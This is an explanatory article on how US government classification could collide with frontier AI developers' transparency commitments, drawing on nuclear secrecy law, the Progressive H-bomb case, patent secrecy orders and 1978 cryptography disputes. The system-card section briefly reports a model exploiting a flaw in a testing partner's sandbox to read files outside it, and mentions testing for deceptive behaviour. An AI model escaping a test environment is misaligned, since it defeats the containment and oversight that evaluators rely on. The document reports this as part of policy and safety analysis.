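# Government classification of frontier AI research and developers' transparency commitments

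## How government secrecy works and what AI developers publish

Governments keep some information secret by classifying it. Once an official marks information as classified, only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it. Developers of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, have made transparency commitments to publish safety information about their models and let outsiders test them. Some of these commitments are promises, and others are legal duties. The two practices conflict when a government wants to classify information that a developer has committed to publish. Most of the relevant law and nearly all the relevant events are American.

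Nuclear weapons provide a mild case of such a collision. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has committed to testing them against thresholds for catastrophic risk and publishing what it finds. Its *System Card* (2026) for a recent model restates that commitment. In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a long document on the model's capabilities and risks. The document covers biological weapons in detail, including a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. People with only basic internet resources scored 25 per cent on average, and people who also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, about two and a half times as much. Anthropic had decided beforehand that a ratio up to 2.8 would keep the risk acceptable and that a ratio of 5 would mean significant additional risk. The same document has only one paragraph on nuclear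 weapons and reports no results.

The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the US Department of Energy that looks after the nuclear arsenal, evaluates Anthropic's models for nuclear risks. It gives Anthropic only high-level metrics and guidance, so the company does not have the full results. Anthropic says that it does not publish the results, but does not say that the government forbade it to. In a separate account, Anthropic wrote that NNSA needed to keep certain information classified, and that the agency drew up a list of warning signs of dangerous nuclear conversations at a classification level that allowed the company to see it. Anthropic built a filter from the list and published how well the filter works, though not how much the underlying model knows about building a bomb. On invented test prompts, the filter caught 94.8 per cent of nuclear weapons queries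 and raised no false alarms.

### Ordinary classification

The White House's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for ordinary classification in the United States. An executive order is a presidential instruction to federal agencies, and this one lets an official classify information only if four conditions hold:

1. The official has the authority to classify, which comes from the President or from a written delegation.
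2. The US government owns the information, produced it, had someone produce it, or controls it.
3. The information falls into one of eight categories. They include scientific and technological matters relating to national security, the vulnerabilities or capabilities of systems, and the development of weapons of mass destruction.
4. The official finds it reasonable to expect damage to national security from unauthorised disclosure, and can identify or describe that damage.

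The expected damage sets the level: Confidential for damage, Secret for serious damage, Top Secret for exceptionally grave damage.

Whether the order covers AI research depends mostly on the condition about government ownership or control. If a federal agency tests a model's hacking skills, the result is government information from the start. If a developer runs the same test on its own computers for its own purposes, the result is private information, which the order does not cover on its face. Contractors, licensees and grantees fall between these cases. If one of them produces something that seems to need classification, the order requires them to protect it and send it to the responsible agency, which has 30 days to decide whether to classify it. Results from joint tests can easily count as government information, since a result that shows a dangerous capability may also describe weaknesses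 in government systems. For example, an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that Anthropic's Mythos model had found weaknesses in highly sensitive government computer systems during an exercise with US intelligence agencies, according to KIRO 7's *Anthropic's Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says*.

To see classified information, a person needs a clearance (an agency's finding that they are eligible), a signed nondisclosure agreement, and a need to know that particular information. The order lets agencies waive the need-to-know condition for historical researchers and for former presidents and senior officials, but it does not list safety testers. An outside tester with a clearance could still see a given result only if an agency agreed that they needed it.

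Anyone who copies, extracts or summarises classified information must carry the marking over into the new document, so a developer could not avoid the secrecy of a test result by paraphrasing it. Information also stays classified after a leak. Under the order, if only a small part of a document is classified, the classifier should, whenever practicable, move that part into a separate classified addendum so that the rest can remain unclassified. But officials may also classify a compilation of individually harmless facts if together they reveal something damaging that no single fact does.

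Every classification needs an end date or an event that ends it. If the official cannot settle on an earlier date or event, the default is ten years, though the official may set a period of up to 25 years. Ten years is a long time in AI development. Anthropic, for example, had Claude Fable 5 in use by early June 2026 and released its successor on 1 September. An official could choose a model's retirement as the event that ends classification, but the order does not require this.

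Some of the order's limits would matter a good deal to AI researchers. Officials may not classify information to hide lawbreaking, spare an agency embarrassment or restrain competition, and they may not classify basic scientific research that has no clear relation to national security. If they have significant doubt about the need for secrecy, they must leave the information unclassified. Enforcement is weak because the rule about doubt creates no right that a court could uphold, and only authorised holders of the information can use the procedure for challenging its classification. Outsiders can ask an agency to review a document for release and can appeal a refusal to an interagency panel, but they must make their case without being able to read the document.

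Under the Atomic Energy Act, information about nuclear weapons and nuclear material, which the Act calls Restricted Data, is born secret. It is secret from the moment anyone creates it, inside or outside the government, even if no official marks it, and it stays secret until an official acts to make it public. Under the executive order, by contrast, information becomes secret only when an official acts to classify it.

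### Restrictions without classification

A government that cannot classify something, or would rather not, can use other tools, such as export controls. These require a licence to send a technology abroad or, in some cases, to share it with a foreign national at home. They limit who may have the technology but do not necessarily restrict what people write about it. In June 2026, Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 after a US export-control directive, but the 319-page document describing the two models stayed public, according to Bike4Mind's archive page *Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5*.

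Contracts can impose secrecy on whoever signs them. An agency can make silence a condition of funding or of access to its data, and it can require signatories to submit their writing for review before they publish. Executive Order 13526's procedure for challenging classification does not cover documents under such review. Developers also use nondisclosure agreements with outsiders to whom they give access. Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues (2026), in *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, favour such agreements for facts too sensitive to publish, such as a detailed breakdown of how a developer divides its computing power between the models it uses internally and the rest. The developer would give those facts to trusted reviewers under an agreement, or to regulators in non-public reports, and publish a summary.

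Under patent law, the government can issue a secrecy order, which forbids an inventor to disclose the invention described in a patent application and delays the patent while the order lasts. The order can cover inventions that the government neither funded nor owns.

Finally, officials can make a request without issuing an order. In June 2026, two White House offices asked OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to a small set of government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) described this as the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied for the time being but objected publicly, writing that it did not believe such a process "should become the long-term default", according to Cybersecurity Dive. Such requests are quick and flexible,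 but courts have no order to review, and the public has no text to read unless one of the parties discloses the request.

### System cards and outside testers

A system card is the report a developer publishes with a model, describing its capabilities, risks, tests and safeguards. Anthropic's card of 1 September 2026 covers Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with stricter and looser safeguards. It is more than 200 pages long, with chapters on catastrophic risks, cyber capabilities, responses to harmful requests, safety when the model acts as an agent on a computer, alignment (whether the model behaves as its developers intend), the model's own welfare, and general ability.

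A good card lets readers follow the developer's reasoning and dispute it. On biological weapons, the September card describes two long virology tasks and reports scores of 0.81 and 0.87, both above Anthropic's 0.80 threshold for notable performance. It also reports that biologists gave the model's help a median rating of 2 on a scale from 0 to 4. Anthropic concludes from these results that the model may be able to significantly help someone with basic technical training make a known weapon, and it applies safeguards accordingly. The card also includes findings a company might prefer to leave out. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour from "very low" to "low", and it reported that the model had exploited a flaw in a testing partner's sandbox, a sealed-off test environment, to read files outside it.

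Anthropic also publishes risk reports on a separate schedule, assessing all its models together. Neither these reports nor its system cards disclose everything, even when no government is involved. When Stanford researchers asked for the main public datasets behind its models, Anthropic declined, saying the information was proprietary, and Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* scored the answer zero. Anthropic also left some thresholds and results on weapons of mass destruction out of the Claude Opus 4 system card because it considered them sensitive, though it gave its outside testing partners the complete assessment.

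Those partners matter because Anthropic ran most of the tests in its September card itself. In external evaluation, people outside the company test a model or review the developer's safety claims. Some of them work at independent bodies such as METR and Apollo Research. METR, a nonprofit, studies how well models carry out long tasks and whether they could speed up AI research. Its findings on the September model agreed with Anthropic's. Apollo Research, which began in Britain, looks for deceptive behaviour in models. External testers can find things the developer missed. Charnock and colleagues describe how David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities.

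Other testers are civil servants at Britain's AI Security Institute and the United States' Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) describes how CAISI began as the AI Safety Institute under President Biden and was renamed under President Trump. Both units tested Claude Opus 4.5 before its release for weapons-related and cyber capabilities, the strength of its safeguards, and misalignment. Anthropic committed to giving them a minimally redacted copy of its capabilities report, so government testers may see more than the public does.

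Governments decide what their AI-testing units may tell the public. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) praised CAISI for publicly comparing Chinese and American models and for publishing research on security vulnerabilities. The letter also cited a Wall Street Journal report of 9 June 2026 that the White House was reining the unit in. According to the report's unnamed sources, as summarised in Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while agencies carried out a new executive order. If the account is right, the public lost a source of test results without anyone having to classify them. METR is less exposed to that kind of instruction, but it needs a developer's consent to get access.

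### Four things a government could make secret

Proposals to "classify AI" can differ widely in what they would make secret: the test and its threshold, the test results, the model's design and weights, or the research methods.

An evaluation consists of a test, which is a set of questions or tasks, and a threshold, which is the score at which a developer or government treats the model as dangerous. In Executive Order 14409 of June 2026, the White House told agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced cyber capabilities. Two months later, it also kept its framework for evaluating models from the public after going through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others (Forlini, 2026, *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*). It is reasonable to hide test questions, because a good test of bomb-making knowledge is partly a list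 of what a bomb-maker needs to know, and a developer that has the questions can train its model on them. These reasons apply less well to the threshold, and hiding it hurts readers more than hiding the questions does, because they can learn little from a score without knowing the level it has to stay under.

A government can keep test results secret even when everyone knows how the test works. A result usually includes both a measure of how dangerous the model proved to be and the dangerous material it produced, such as a working attack or a weapon design. A developer can often publish the measure without the material, as Anthropic did with its bioweapons trial. NNSA similarly gives the company high-level metrics and keeps the detail, but the public gets neither.

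A model's weights are the numbers it acquires in training. Anyone with the weights, the model's design and enough computing power can run the model, so developers such as Anthropic guard the weights against theft and do not publish them. Classifying the weights would remove little from a system card, but every engineer and outside tester with direct access to them would need a clearance.

**Research methods** are the techniques for training, testing and controlling models. They remain useful after any single model is replaced, and researchers elsewhere build on them, so secrecy would affect much more than one company's product. It could also cover safety work, because a paper on how to monitor a model is useful to someone who wants to evade the monitor. Charnock and colleagues raise that concern about developers' own disclosures and recommend that developers publish high-level summaries and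 give the details to trusted reviewers. Executive Order 13526 protects basic research from classification only where it has no clear relation to national security, and a government that regards frontier AI as a security matter could read that protection narrowly.

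## 1939 to 1979: How nuclear knowledge became secret from birth

### Physicists censor themselves

Physicists began keeping nuclear research secret before any government asked them to. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian refugee, had worked since 1933 on the idea of a chain reaction, in which a neutron (an uncharged particle) strikes an atomic nucleus and makes it release more neutrons, which strike further nuclei. He patented the idea and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. In 1935 he suggested that physicists in Britain, the United States and perhaps one or two other countries share dangerous results only with each other. *Scientists with a secret*, by the historian Spencer Weart, reports that Britain's leading physicists responded coolly. They thought his chain reaction could not work, which was true of the versions he then had in mind, and they were not used to secrecy in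 science.

In December 1938 chemists in Berlin split uranium with neutrons. Szilard, by then in New York, wrote to Frédéric Joliot, who led the main French team, that splitting uranium might release more neutrons and make bombs possible, and that perhaps nobody should publish on it. Enrico Fermi, Columbia University's leading nuclear physicist, had already answered the same plea with "Nuts!" In March 1939 the French and Columbia groups separately found that splitting uranium does release more neutrons. The French published at once, while the Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review* but asked it to delay printing.

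Szilard and his friends then proposed an arrangement that would let scientists keep credit for their discoveries while delaying publication. They would submit papers as usual to fix the date of discovery, journals would hold the papers back, and cooperating laboratories in four countries would receive the manuscripts. Prominent British physicists and several American laboratories agreed, but Joliot refused. His team doubted that everyone would keep to the pact, and feared losing priority and the money they needed to develop nuclear power. They had also read an American news release wrongly reporting that a group in Washington had already made their discovery. In April they published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission (the true figure is about 2.5). Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed.

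The second attempt succeeded, largely because war had broken out. Szilard withheld his own paper on reactors in February 1940, and Louis Turner of Princeton withheld one that suggested a route to plutonium, a new bomb material. That June two Berkeley physicists published the first step towards making plutonium without noticing its connection with fission, and British scientists protested. Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin then persuaded journal editors, without government involvement, to send fission papers to a committee of physicists before printing them. The committee let harmless papers through and circulated sensitive ones to a limited number of researchers. Breit told the editors that he expected to publish the sensitive papers eventually, with their original dates.

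A Soviet physicist noticed how few American papers on the nucleus were appearing and concluded that the United States had classified the subject. Arvin Quist mentions this in *Security Classification of Information*, a history written largely for people who classify information for the US Energy Department.

### The graphite measurement

The best-known withheld result was a measurement of how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. A reactor running on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing many of them. Graphite, a form of carbon, was the convenient choice, while heavy water was scarce. In spring 1940 Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured carbon's absorption at 3.0 millibarns; lower absorption is better for a reactor. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to keep the number secret, but he complied when George Pegram, a senior Columbia physicist,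 asked.

In January 1941 Walther Bothe and Peter Jensen, working in Heidelberg, put the figure at 7.5, just under the 7.8 that a German colleague had calculated as the most a reactor could tolerate. Germany gave up on graphite and turned to heavy water, which it never had enough of. Weart thought publishing the American number might conceivably have changed the course of the war, and Quist suggested it might have significantly altered the German programme.

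Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reworked the wartime data and reached a less dramatic account. Both sides had used a wrong value for how strongly carbon scatters neutrons, which distorted their absorption figures by about 20 per cent. Fermi's 3.0 was close to the modern 3.15 almost certainly by accident, and a repeat in 1942 gave 4.9. The German graphite really was unsuitable because it contained more boron, a strong neutron absorber, than any graphite in Fermi's experiments. With modern values, its absorption is 7.7, compared with 4.1 for the purified graphite American industry produced for the first reactor.

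Wilhelm Hanle identified the boron behind the German mistake within months, though Bothe apparently never learned of his result directly. Germany's larger difficulty was getting pure enough material. American firms had an exceptionally pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania, while Germany was short of coke even for steel. The secret American number would have supported Werner Heisenberg's 1939 estimate of 3.0 and might have led German physicists to look for impurities sooner, but it would not have given them clean graphite. MIRI's *Leó Szilárd and the Danger of Nuclear Weapons* (2015) similarly concludes that Szilard's efforts as a whole probably slowed the German project in expectation, but may not have made much difference because the project was far behind for other reasons.

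### The Atomic Energy Acts

The Manhattan Project, the US Army's wartime programme to build the bomb, replaced the physicists' voluntary system with military secrecy. After the war, Congress had to decide how much of that secrecy to keep. Senator Brien McMahon's first bill, in December 1945, would have restricted related technical information but not basic science. Legislators found it hard to separate the two. In February 1946, news broke of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, and the bill's section on "dissemination" of information became a section on "control".

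The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created the category of Restricted Data, which covered "all data" on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, and generating power from that material. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which replaced it and is still the governing law, added weapon design. Neither definition mentions who created the data or who owns it, so on a literal reading the born-secret rule covers even a calculation in a private notebook. Quist notes that a person without a clearance may lawfully produce such data and then have no right to possess it. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein, officials came to read "all data" very literally over the years, which the people who devised the category do not seem to have foreseen. Read this way, the definition also covers data generated by a computer, which is one reason tests of AI models' nuclear knowledge are hard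 to publish.

Congress limited this power by allowing the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the civilian agency that took over from the Army, to remove information from the category but not to expand it.

Under the 1946 Act, a person who disclosed Restricted Data to injure the United States or help a foreign nation could face death or life imprisonment. Congress removed the death penalty for this offense in 1969. A separate provision of the 1954 Act covers people who disclose the data with only "reason to believe" that it will have such an effect. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, an order to stop a disclosure in advance. An injunction against a publisher amounts to a prior restraint, the form of censorship that American courts tolerate least.

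Section 142 of the 1954 Act requires the AEC, whose role the Energy Department later inherited, to decide from time to time which Restricted Data can be published "without undue risk to the common defense and security" and to declassify it. The 1946 test was stricter, allowing release only if publication would not adversely affect security. The 1954 Act also requires continuous review, but Restricted Data has no expiry date. The Energy and Defense Departments can jointly move information that mainly concerns the military use of weapons into a category called Formerly Restricted Data. Despite the name, this material is still classified, though people with ordinary military clearances can see it.

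The main purpose of the 1954 Act was to let companies build nuclear power stations. In 1955 the AEC began issuing access permits, which let private firms see Restricted Data with civilian uses, and it created a limited "L" clearance for the less sensitive material. Officials also relaxed the born-secret rule for research on new ways of separating uranium isotopes, the step that yields bomb-grade uranium. This work became classified only when a method showed a reasonable potential to produce practical quantities, a stage Quist called "adolescence".

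The government mostly applied the rule to private citizens and companies through requests. In 1950 the AEC asked *Scientific American* to cut passages from an article on the hydrogen bomb by the physicist Hans Bethe. The magazine complied and destroyed the printing plates for those passages, along with 3,000 finished copies. In the 1960s the AEC asked four companies to stop private research on gas centrifuges, a method of enriching uranium, and they did. Since 1998, Energy Department rules have required the secretary or deputy secretary to make personally, in writing, any decision that privately generated information is Restricted Data. The first decision under those rules, in 2001, concerned laser enrichment.

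### Phillips and Morland

In 1976 John Aristotle Phillips, a Princeton undergraduate, designed an atomic bomb on paper from public information. He wanted to show how easily others could do the same, and argued that "if I could design a bomb, almost any intelligent person could". The paper became classified, so nobody could lawfully circulate it in the United States. Phillips concluded that the government needed stronger safeguards on plutonium, since people could work out the design themselves.

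The other amateur, Howard Morland, was a freelance journalist who had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry. In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly with a circulation of about 40,000, commissioned him to write about secrecy in nuclear weapons production. Morland and his editors hoped to bring ordinary readers into the debate about the arsenal. At Morland's request, Congressman Ronald Dellums sent the Energy Department questions about plutonium production, and the department classified the questions.

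Morland spent six months figuring out how a hydrogen bomb works. He read public material, toured weapons plants and interviewed government employees with the department's permission, usually telling them who he was and what he wanted. He had no clearance and never had access to classified documents on nuclear weapons, although someone may have revealed a secret in conversation. A draft reached George Rathjens, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who urged the magazine not to print it and then sent it to the department. In March 1979 the editors submitted the final draft themselves. Officials offered to rewrite the article without the Restricted Data, and the magazine refused, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. The government went to court, and on 9 March Judge Robert Warren temporarily barred publication.

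For the hearing, the magazine's lawyers accepted security clearances so that they could read the classified evidence. Morland and the editors declined clearances because the required agreements would have stopped them from publishing. As a result, their lawyers could not tell them what the most important evidence against them was.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Warren (1979) recounts two government arguments about Morland's sources. The first was that parts of the article had never appeared in public. The second, much broader argument was that even public facts could become secret "when drawn together, synthesized and collated", if the combination threatened immediate, direct and irreparable harm. Bethe, whose own article the AEC had cut in 1950, swore that the public literature did not reveal the design Morland described, but Theodore Postol, a scientist at the government's Argonne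 laboratory, swore that any competent physicist could derive it from an encyclopedia article.

Warren granted the government a preliminary injunction on 28 March. He could not find some of the article's ideas in public sources, and he gave weight to the skill Morland had needed to pick out the relevant facts. He accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb takes a large industry and many scientists. But he thought it might let a medium-sized country move faster by sparing it "blind alleys". As an example, he cited French physicists who left an elementary idea out of their account of the chain reaction in the late 1930s, which nobody noticed for about a year.

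Warren's main reason was what he called a "disparity of risk". Wrongly stopping the magazine would infringe a cherished right, but that mistake could later be corrected, whereas wrongly letting it publish might lead to nuclear war. This reasoning favours the censor whenever the feared harm is large enough, even if publication is unlikely to cause it. The government had claimed only that publication would substantially increase the risk of hydrogen bombs spreading, or spreading sooner. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, the Supreme Court had refused to stop newspapers printing a classified history of the Vietnam War. Warren found that this case was different because those papers were historical, the government had shown little harm from them beyond embarrassment, and a specific statute now applied.

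The Federation of American Scientists, whose members included half of America's Nobel laureates, urged the two sides to settle out of court. It warned that other technologies, such as recombinant DNA, could produce the same conflict. Warren admired the suggestion, but the parties did not settle.

The injunction did not keep the information secret for long. A researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found a detailed government report about hydrogen weapons on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. The government said it had declassified the report by mistake, and in June Warren ruled that the mistake did not put the contents in the public domain. Scientists at Argonne complained to a senator that the government's own sworn statements had in effect confirmed Morland's design. The Energy Department classified their letter, and a student newspaper in Berkeley printed it in full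 despite a court order. Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who collected nuclear weapons information as a hobby, wrote a long letter explaining what he had deduced from public sources. The *Madison Press Connection* published it on 16 September.

The government dropped its cases as moot. On 1 October the U.S. Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), dismissed the appeal without ruling on the merits. Morland's article appeared in November, and the Justice Department later announced that it would not prosecute anyone. Parker (2009), in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*, treats Warren's opinion as a continuing precedent. The precedent is weak because it is a single trial judge's preliminary ruling, no higher court ruled on its merits, and it rests on a nuclear statute with no counterpart for AI research.

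### What secrecy achieved and what it cost

Secrecy probably delayed the spread of nuclear weapons. Warren noted that only five countries had the hydrogen bomb 26 years after the first American test, though the cost and difficulty of building one would account for much of that. Quist reports that between 1955 and 1978 the government declassified a great deal of nuclear information to promote nuclear power and gain influence over foreign programmes. Some of it helped other countries towards weapons more than expected, and officials regretted the releases more after India's nuclear explosion of 1974. They believed they could not reclassify what they had released, so in 1981 Congress let the Energy Department restrict some nuclear information that was no longer classified.

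Secrecy gains less time when more people are working on the same problem. In *Security Classification of Information*, Quist argues that classifying basic research rarely does more than delay others, because several groups tend to be close to an important discovery at once. Three groups measured the neutrons from fission within weeks of each other in 1939, and by the end of 1940 scientists in six countries were studying military uses of uranium. A committee under the physicist Richard Tolman, which advised the government on declassification in 1945, thought close control might make sense if war was likely within five or ten years, but warned that the same control would weaken the country disastrously over twenty years.

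Secrecy began to harm science during the war. Manhattan Project staff could see only what they needed for their own tasks. Szilard, a critic of this rule, told the Senate that it had delayed the discovery that enough light uranium for a bomb could be separated. He said that without the rule the United States would most likely have had bombs before the invasion of Europe, though this was a guess. Quist describes more general harms: fewer experts check classified work, so errors last longer; laboratories repeat each other's experiments; and good scientists go elsewhere because they want to publish.

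Secrecy could also keep safety knowledge from the people who needed it. Staff at an Oak Ridge plant that handled solutions of highly enriched uranium reportedly learned only through a chance visit by a Los Alamos scientist that the solutions could start an accidental chain reaction. Quist is cautious about this story because a colleague told him that the staff already knew of the danger and that later measurements showed the original equipment to be safe. But the staff adopted a larger safety margin because of the visit, and the secrecy rules discouraged such exchanges.

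The public had even less chance to check. Quist believes that unnecessary secrecy about radioactive fallout from bomb tests in the 1950s and 1960s probably did much to destroy the AEC's credibility. Aryeh Neier, a civil liberties advocate, warned in 1980 that officials could use the born-secret rule to suppress reporting on accidents. His examples included plutonium releases from the Rocky Flats weapons plant near Denver and the 1961 crash of a B-52 bomber in North Carolina. Weapons engineers judged that a single safety switch had kept one of the plane's bombs from detonating. Some of the secrecy in such cases protected weapon designs, but it also gave the agency responsible for the hazard control over most of the evidence.

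### Why the rule could work at all

The born-secret rule was easier to apply to nuclear weapons than its wording suggests. Szilard had few people to persuade when he began his campaign. In early 1939, only the Paris and Columbia groups were running the crucial neutron experiment, and nearly all important American physics papers passed through one journal editor's office, so Breit could censor a whole field by writing letters.

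Scarce materials were a second barrier when secrecy failed. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, testified in 1945 that obtaining the uranium or plutonium had been harder than building the bomb. Phillips and Morland had designs but no material. A country that read Morland's article would still have needed reactors or enrichment plants, which are expensive and hard to hide.

The 1946 Act also gave the government a near-monopoly on nuclear work, from uranium mining to finished weapons, and ownership of essentially all the fissionable material in the country. Most nuclear data therefore came from its own facilities, among people who already had clearances, so it seldom had to enforce the rule against anyone else. Quist contrasts this with conventional weapons technology, much of which private firms developed themselves and then offered to the government. As the AEC opened nuclear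 power to industry after 1954, more of the data began to originate outside its control, and the agency came to depend on companies agreeing to its requests. *The Progressive* was the first private party to refuse and face a lawsuit, and the information was in print six months later.

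## 1951 to 2012: Secrecy disputes over patents, cryptography and virus research

The US government has no born-secret rule outside the nuclear field, so officials used patent law, export controls and requests to try to keep some work by private inventors and university researchers secret. These inventors and researchers had more in common with today's AI researchers than bomb designers did, because many of them wanted to publish and people could use their ideas without uranium.

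### Secrecy orders on patents

To get a patent, an inventor must describe the invention in enough detail for a skilled person to make and use it. In both world wars the US government held back patents that might help an enemy, and the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 extended that power into peacetime. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) reports that a peace treaty with Japan was at that time about to end the wartime rules and release the inventions they kept secret.

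Patent Office staff first screen each application against a list of sensitive technologies. The 1971 list included chemical warfare agents, but also solar generators and inflatable boats. It is the most recent version the public can read, because the government blacked out almost all of the 2009 list. Inventors therefore get little warning that their work might lead to a secrecy order.

The U.S. Code's *Secrecy of Certain Inventions and Filing Applications in Foreign Country* sets the rules for issuing a secrecy order. If the government has a property interest in an invention, an agency head only has to believe that publication "might" harm national security. For a purely private invention, the Commissioner of Patents shows the application to the defence agencies if publication might be harmful, and an agency head must then conclude that it "would" be. The Commissioner must then issue the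 order, and no judge takes part in the process.

The Federal Register (2025) describes three types of secrecy order. The mildest lets the applicant use the technical data fairly widely but bars any disclosure that would break export law. Another requires the contents of the application to be handled like other classified material. A general order covers cases that fit neither description. An inventor who breaks an order can lose the patent and all claims against the government, and can face a fine of $10,000 and two years in prison.

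A secrecy order lasts one year, but the agency can renew it repeatedly by finding that the national interest still requires it. During a declared national emergency, the order stays in force without renewal until six months after the emergency ends. Because President Truman declared such an emergency in 1950, the one-year limit had little effect until 1979. One application for a hand-operated cipher device, filed in 1936, stayed secret until 2000.

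Inventors can petition the Patent Office to lift an order, but the office forwards the petition to the defence agency concerned. Inventors can then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. The Patent Office expects only about five petitions to lift an order each year, and about 20 to modify one or permit some disclosure.

Inventors can also ask the agency that requested the secrecy order for compensation, once the Patent Office has found that their application would otherwise earn a patent. If the two sides cannot agree, the agency may pay up to 75 per cent of what it considers fair, and the inventor can sue. The patent attorney Steve Hansen points out that an inventor who was never allowed to sell something has little evidence of what it would have earned. A House of Representatives committee concluded in 1980 that the right to compensation "appears more illusory than real".

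*Your patent sucks* (Hansen, 2026) gives the latest count of secrecy orders in force as 6,543. The total rose from 5,915 at the end of fiscal 2020 to 6,471 at the end of fiscal 2024, according to Patent Office figures in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. In fiscal 2024 the office imposed 356 new orders, almost three times as many as the year before, and lifted 40. Of the 674 new orders imposed from fiscal 2020 through fiscal 2024, 76 went to private inventors and the rest to people who worked for the government or under contract to it. Private inventors received another 18 in fiscal 2025.

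That mix helps explain why the orders stay in place. A defence contractor whose invention becomes secret often works under secrecy rules already and wants further contracts from the same agency. Private inventors have more reason to object, but they struggle to get a court to hear them. Nestor found only one case in which inventors seriously argued that a secrecy order violated their First Amendment right to free speech. They had invented a way to protect aircraft from heat-seeking missiles and complained that the order had stopped them from talking to potential customers. The government had lifted the order by the time the court ruled in 2015. The Air Force argued that the injury was in the past, and the court agreed that it had no live dispute to decide.

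Inventors who obey a secrecy order until it ends may lose the chance to challenge it. If they sue earlier, the government may withhold the evidence as a state secret. Nestor thinks that the Act as a whole might survive a constitutional challenge, but that a private inventor could have a strong case against a particular order. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) calls orders on private inventors "constitutionally suspect" because they are prior restraints.

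The Act would be a poor tool for controlling AI research in general, because it applies only when someone seeks a patent. A company that keeps a training method as a trade secret does not submit it to the Patent Office. A researcher who publishes first leaves the government with little to suppress, and since 2013 American patent law has been more favorable to inventors who disclose their work before they file. The House committee saw the same problem in 1980, noting that private inventors had to choose between publishing without ownership and applying for a patent that the government might keep secret.

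### The cryptography orders of 1978

Cryptography, the science of secret writing, was mainly a government and military subject until the 1970s, when university researchers began making important discoveries. That worried the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, because good encryption makes those communications harder to read.

In 1977 an NSA employee named Meyer wrote to the IEEE, a professional body for engineers that was planning a symposium on cryptography. Meyer suggested that publishing a paper on the subject could legally count as exporting a weapon. Martin Hellman, a Stanford cryptographer, asked the university's lawyer whether his group could safely continue to publish. The symposium went ahead and the government took no action, but faculty advisers presented some graduate students' papers so that the universities would provide legal support. The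 National Academies' *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982) reports that Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, denied any attempt to suppress scholarly work. A Senate committee had found that Meyer wrote the letter on personal initiative.

In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied, through an affiliated foundation, for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a professor there. Six months later Davida received a secrecy order, which lasted about two months. Applicants can petition against such an order, usually by arguing that the material is already public, but in this case they did not need to. Howard W. Bremer wrote in July 1978 that the university's administration had apparently got the order lifted through other channels (*Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock*).

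Carl Nicolai and three partners invented the "phasorphone", a voice scrambler for citizens' band and marine radio that could also be adapted for telephones. Time put its cost at about $100, far less than similar devices on the market, and reported that the inventors had turned down NSA research contracts and then consulting work. They applied for a patent in October 1977. In April 1978 they too received a secrecy order, which did not tell them who had asked for it or why, according to Reason's *Data Privacy*.

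According to an internal NSA history, since declassified, neither the agency's research directorate nor the one responsible for protecting American communications thought the scrambler should be secret. One senior official noted that it made clever use of well-known techniques. Inman overruled them, choosing to "err on the side of national security", according to the passage in Schneier on Security's *Newly Unclassified NSA Document on Cryptography in the 1970s* (2021). The inventors protested vigorously and the government backed down. The inventors also obtained a Canadian patent, which suggests, according to a comment published with the document, that they had permission to file abroad by about October 1978, roughly six months after the order.

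Both orders failed quickly because the ideas were already in open literature, so secrecy would have protected little, and because the inventors did not need the NSA's goodwill. A university or a group of entrepreneurs could protest publicly, which a defence contractor would avoid. Davida and Inman later testified to Congress in hearings on *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas*. The NSA has made little use of secrecy orders in recent years, sponsoring none of the 318 new ones in fiscal years 2020 to 2023 and two in 2024.

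### Voluntary review of papers

The NSA then asked cryptographers to let it read their papers before publication, and Landau reports in *Primes, Codes and the National Security Agency* that the agency obtained an agreement to do so. The arrangement restrained only authors who chose to cooperate. It resembled the committee that Gregory Breit set up for fission papers in 1940, except that the reviewers worked for an intelligence agency.

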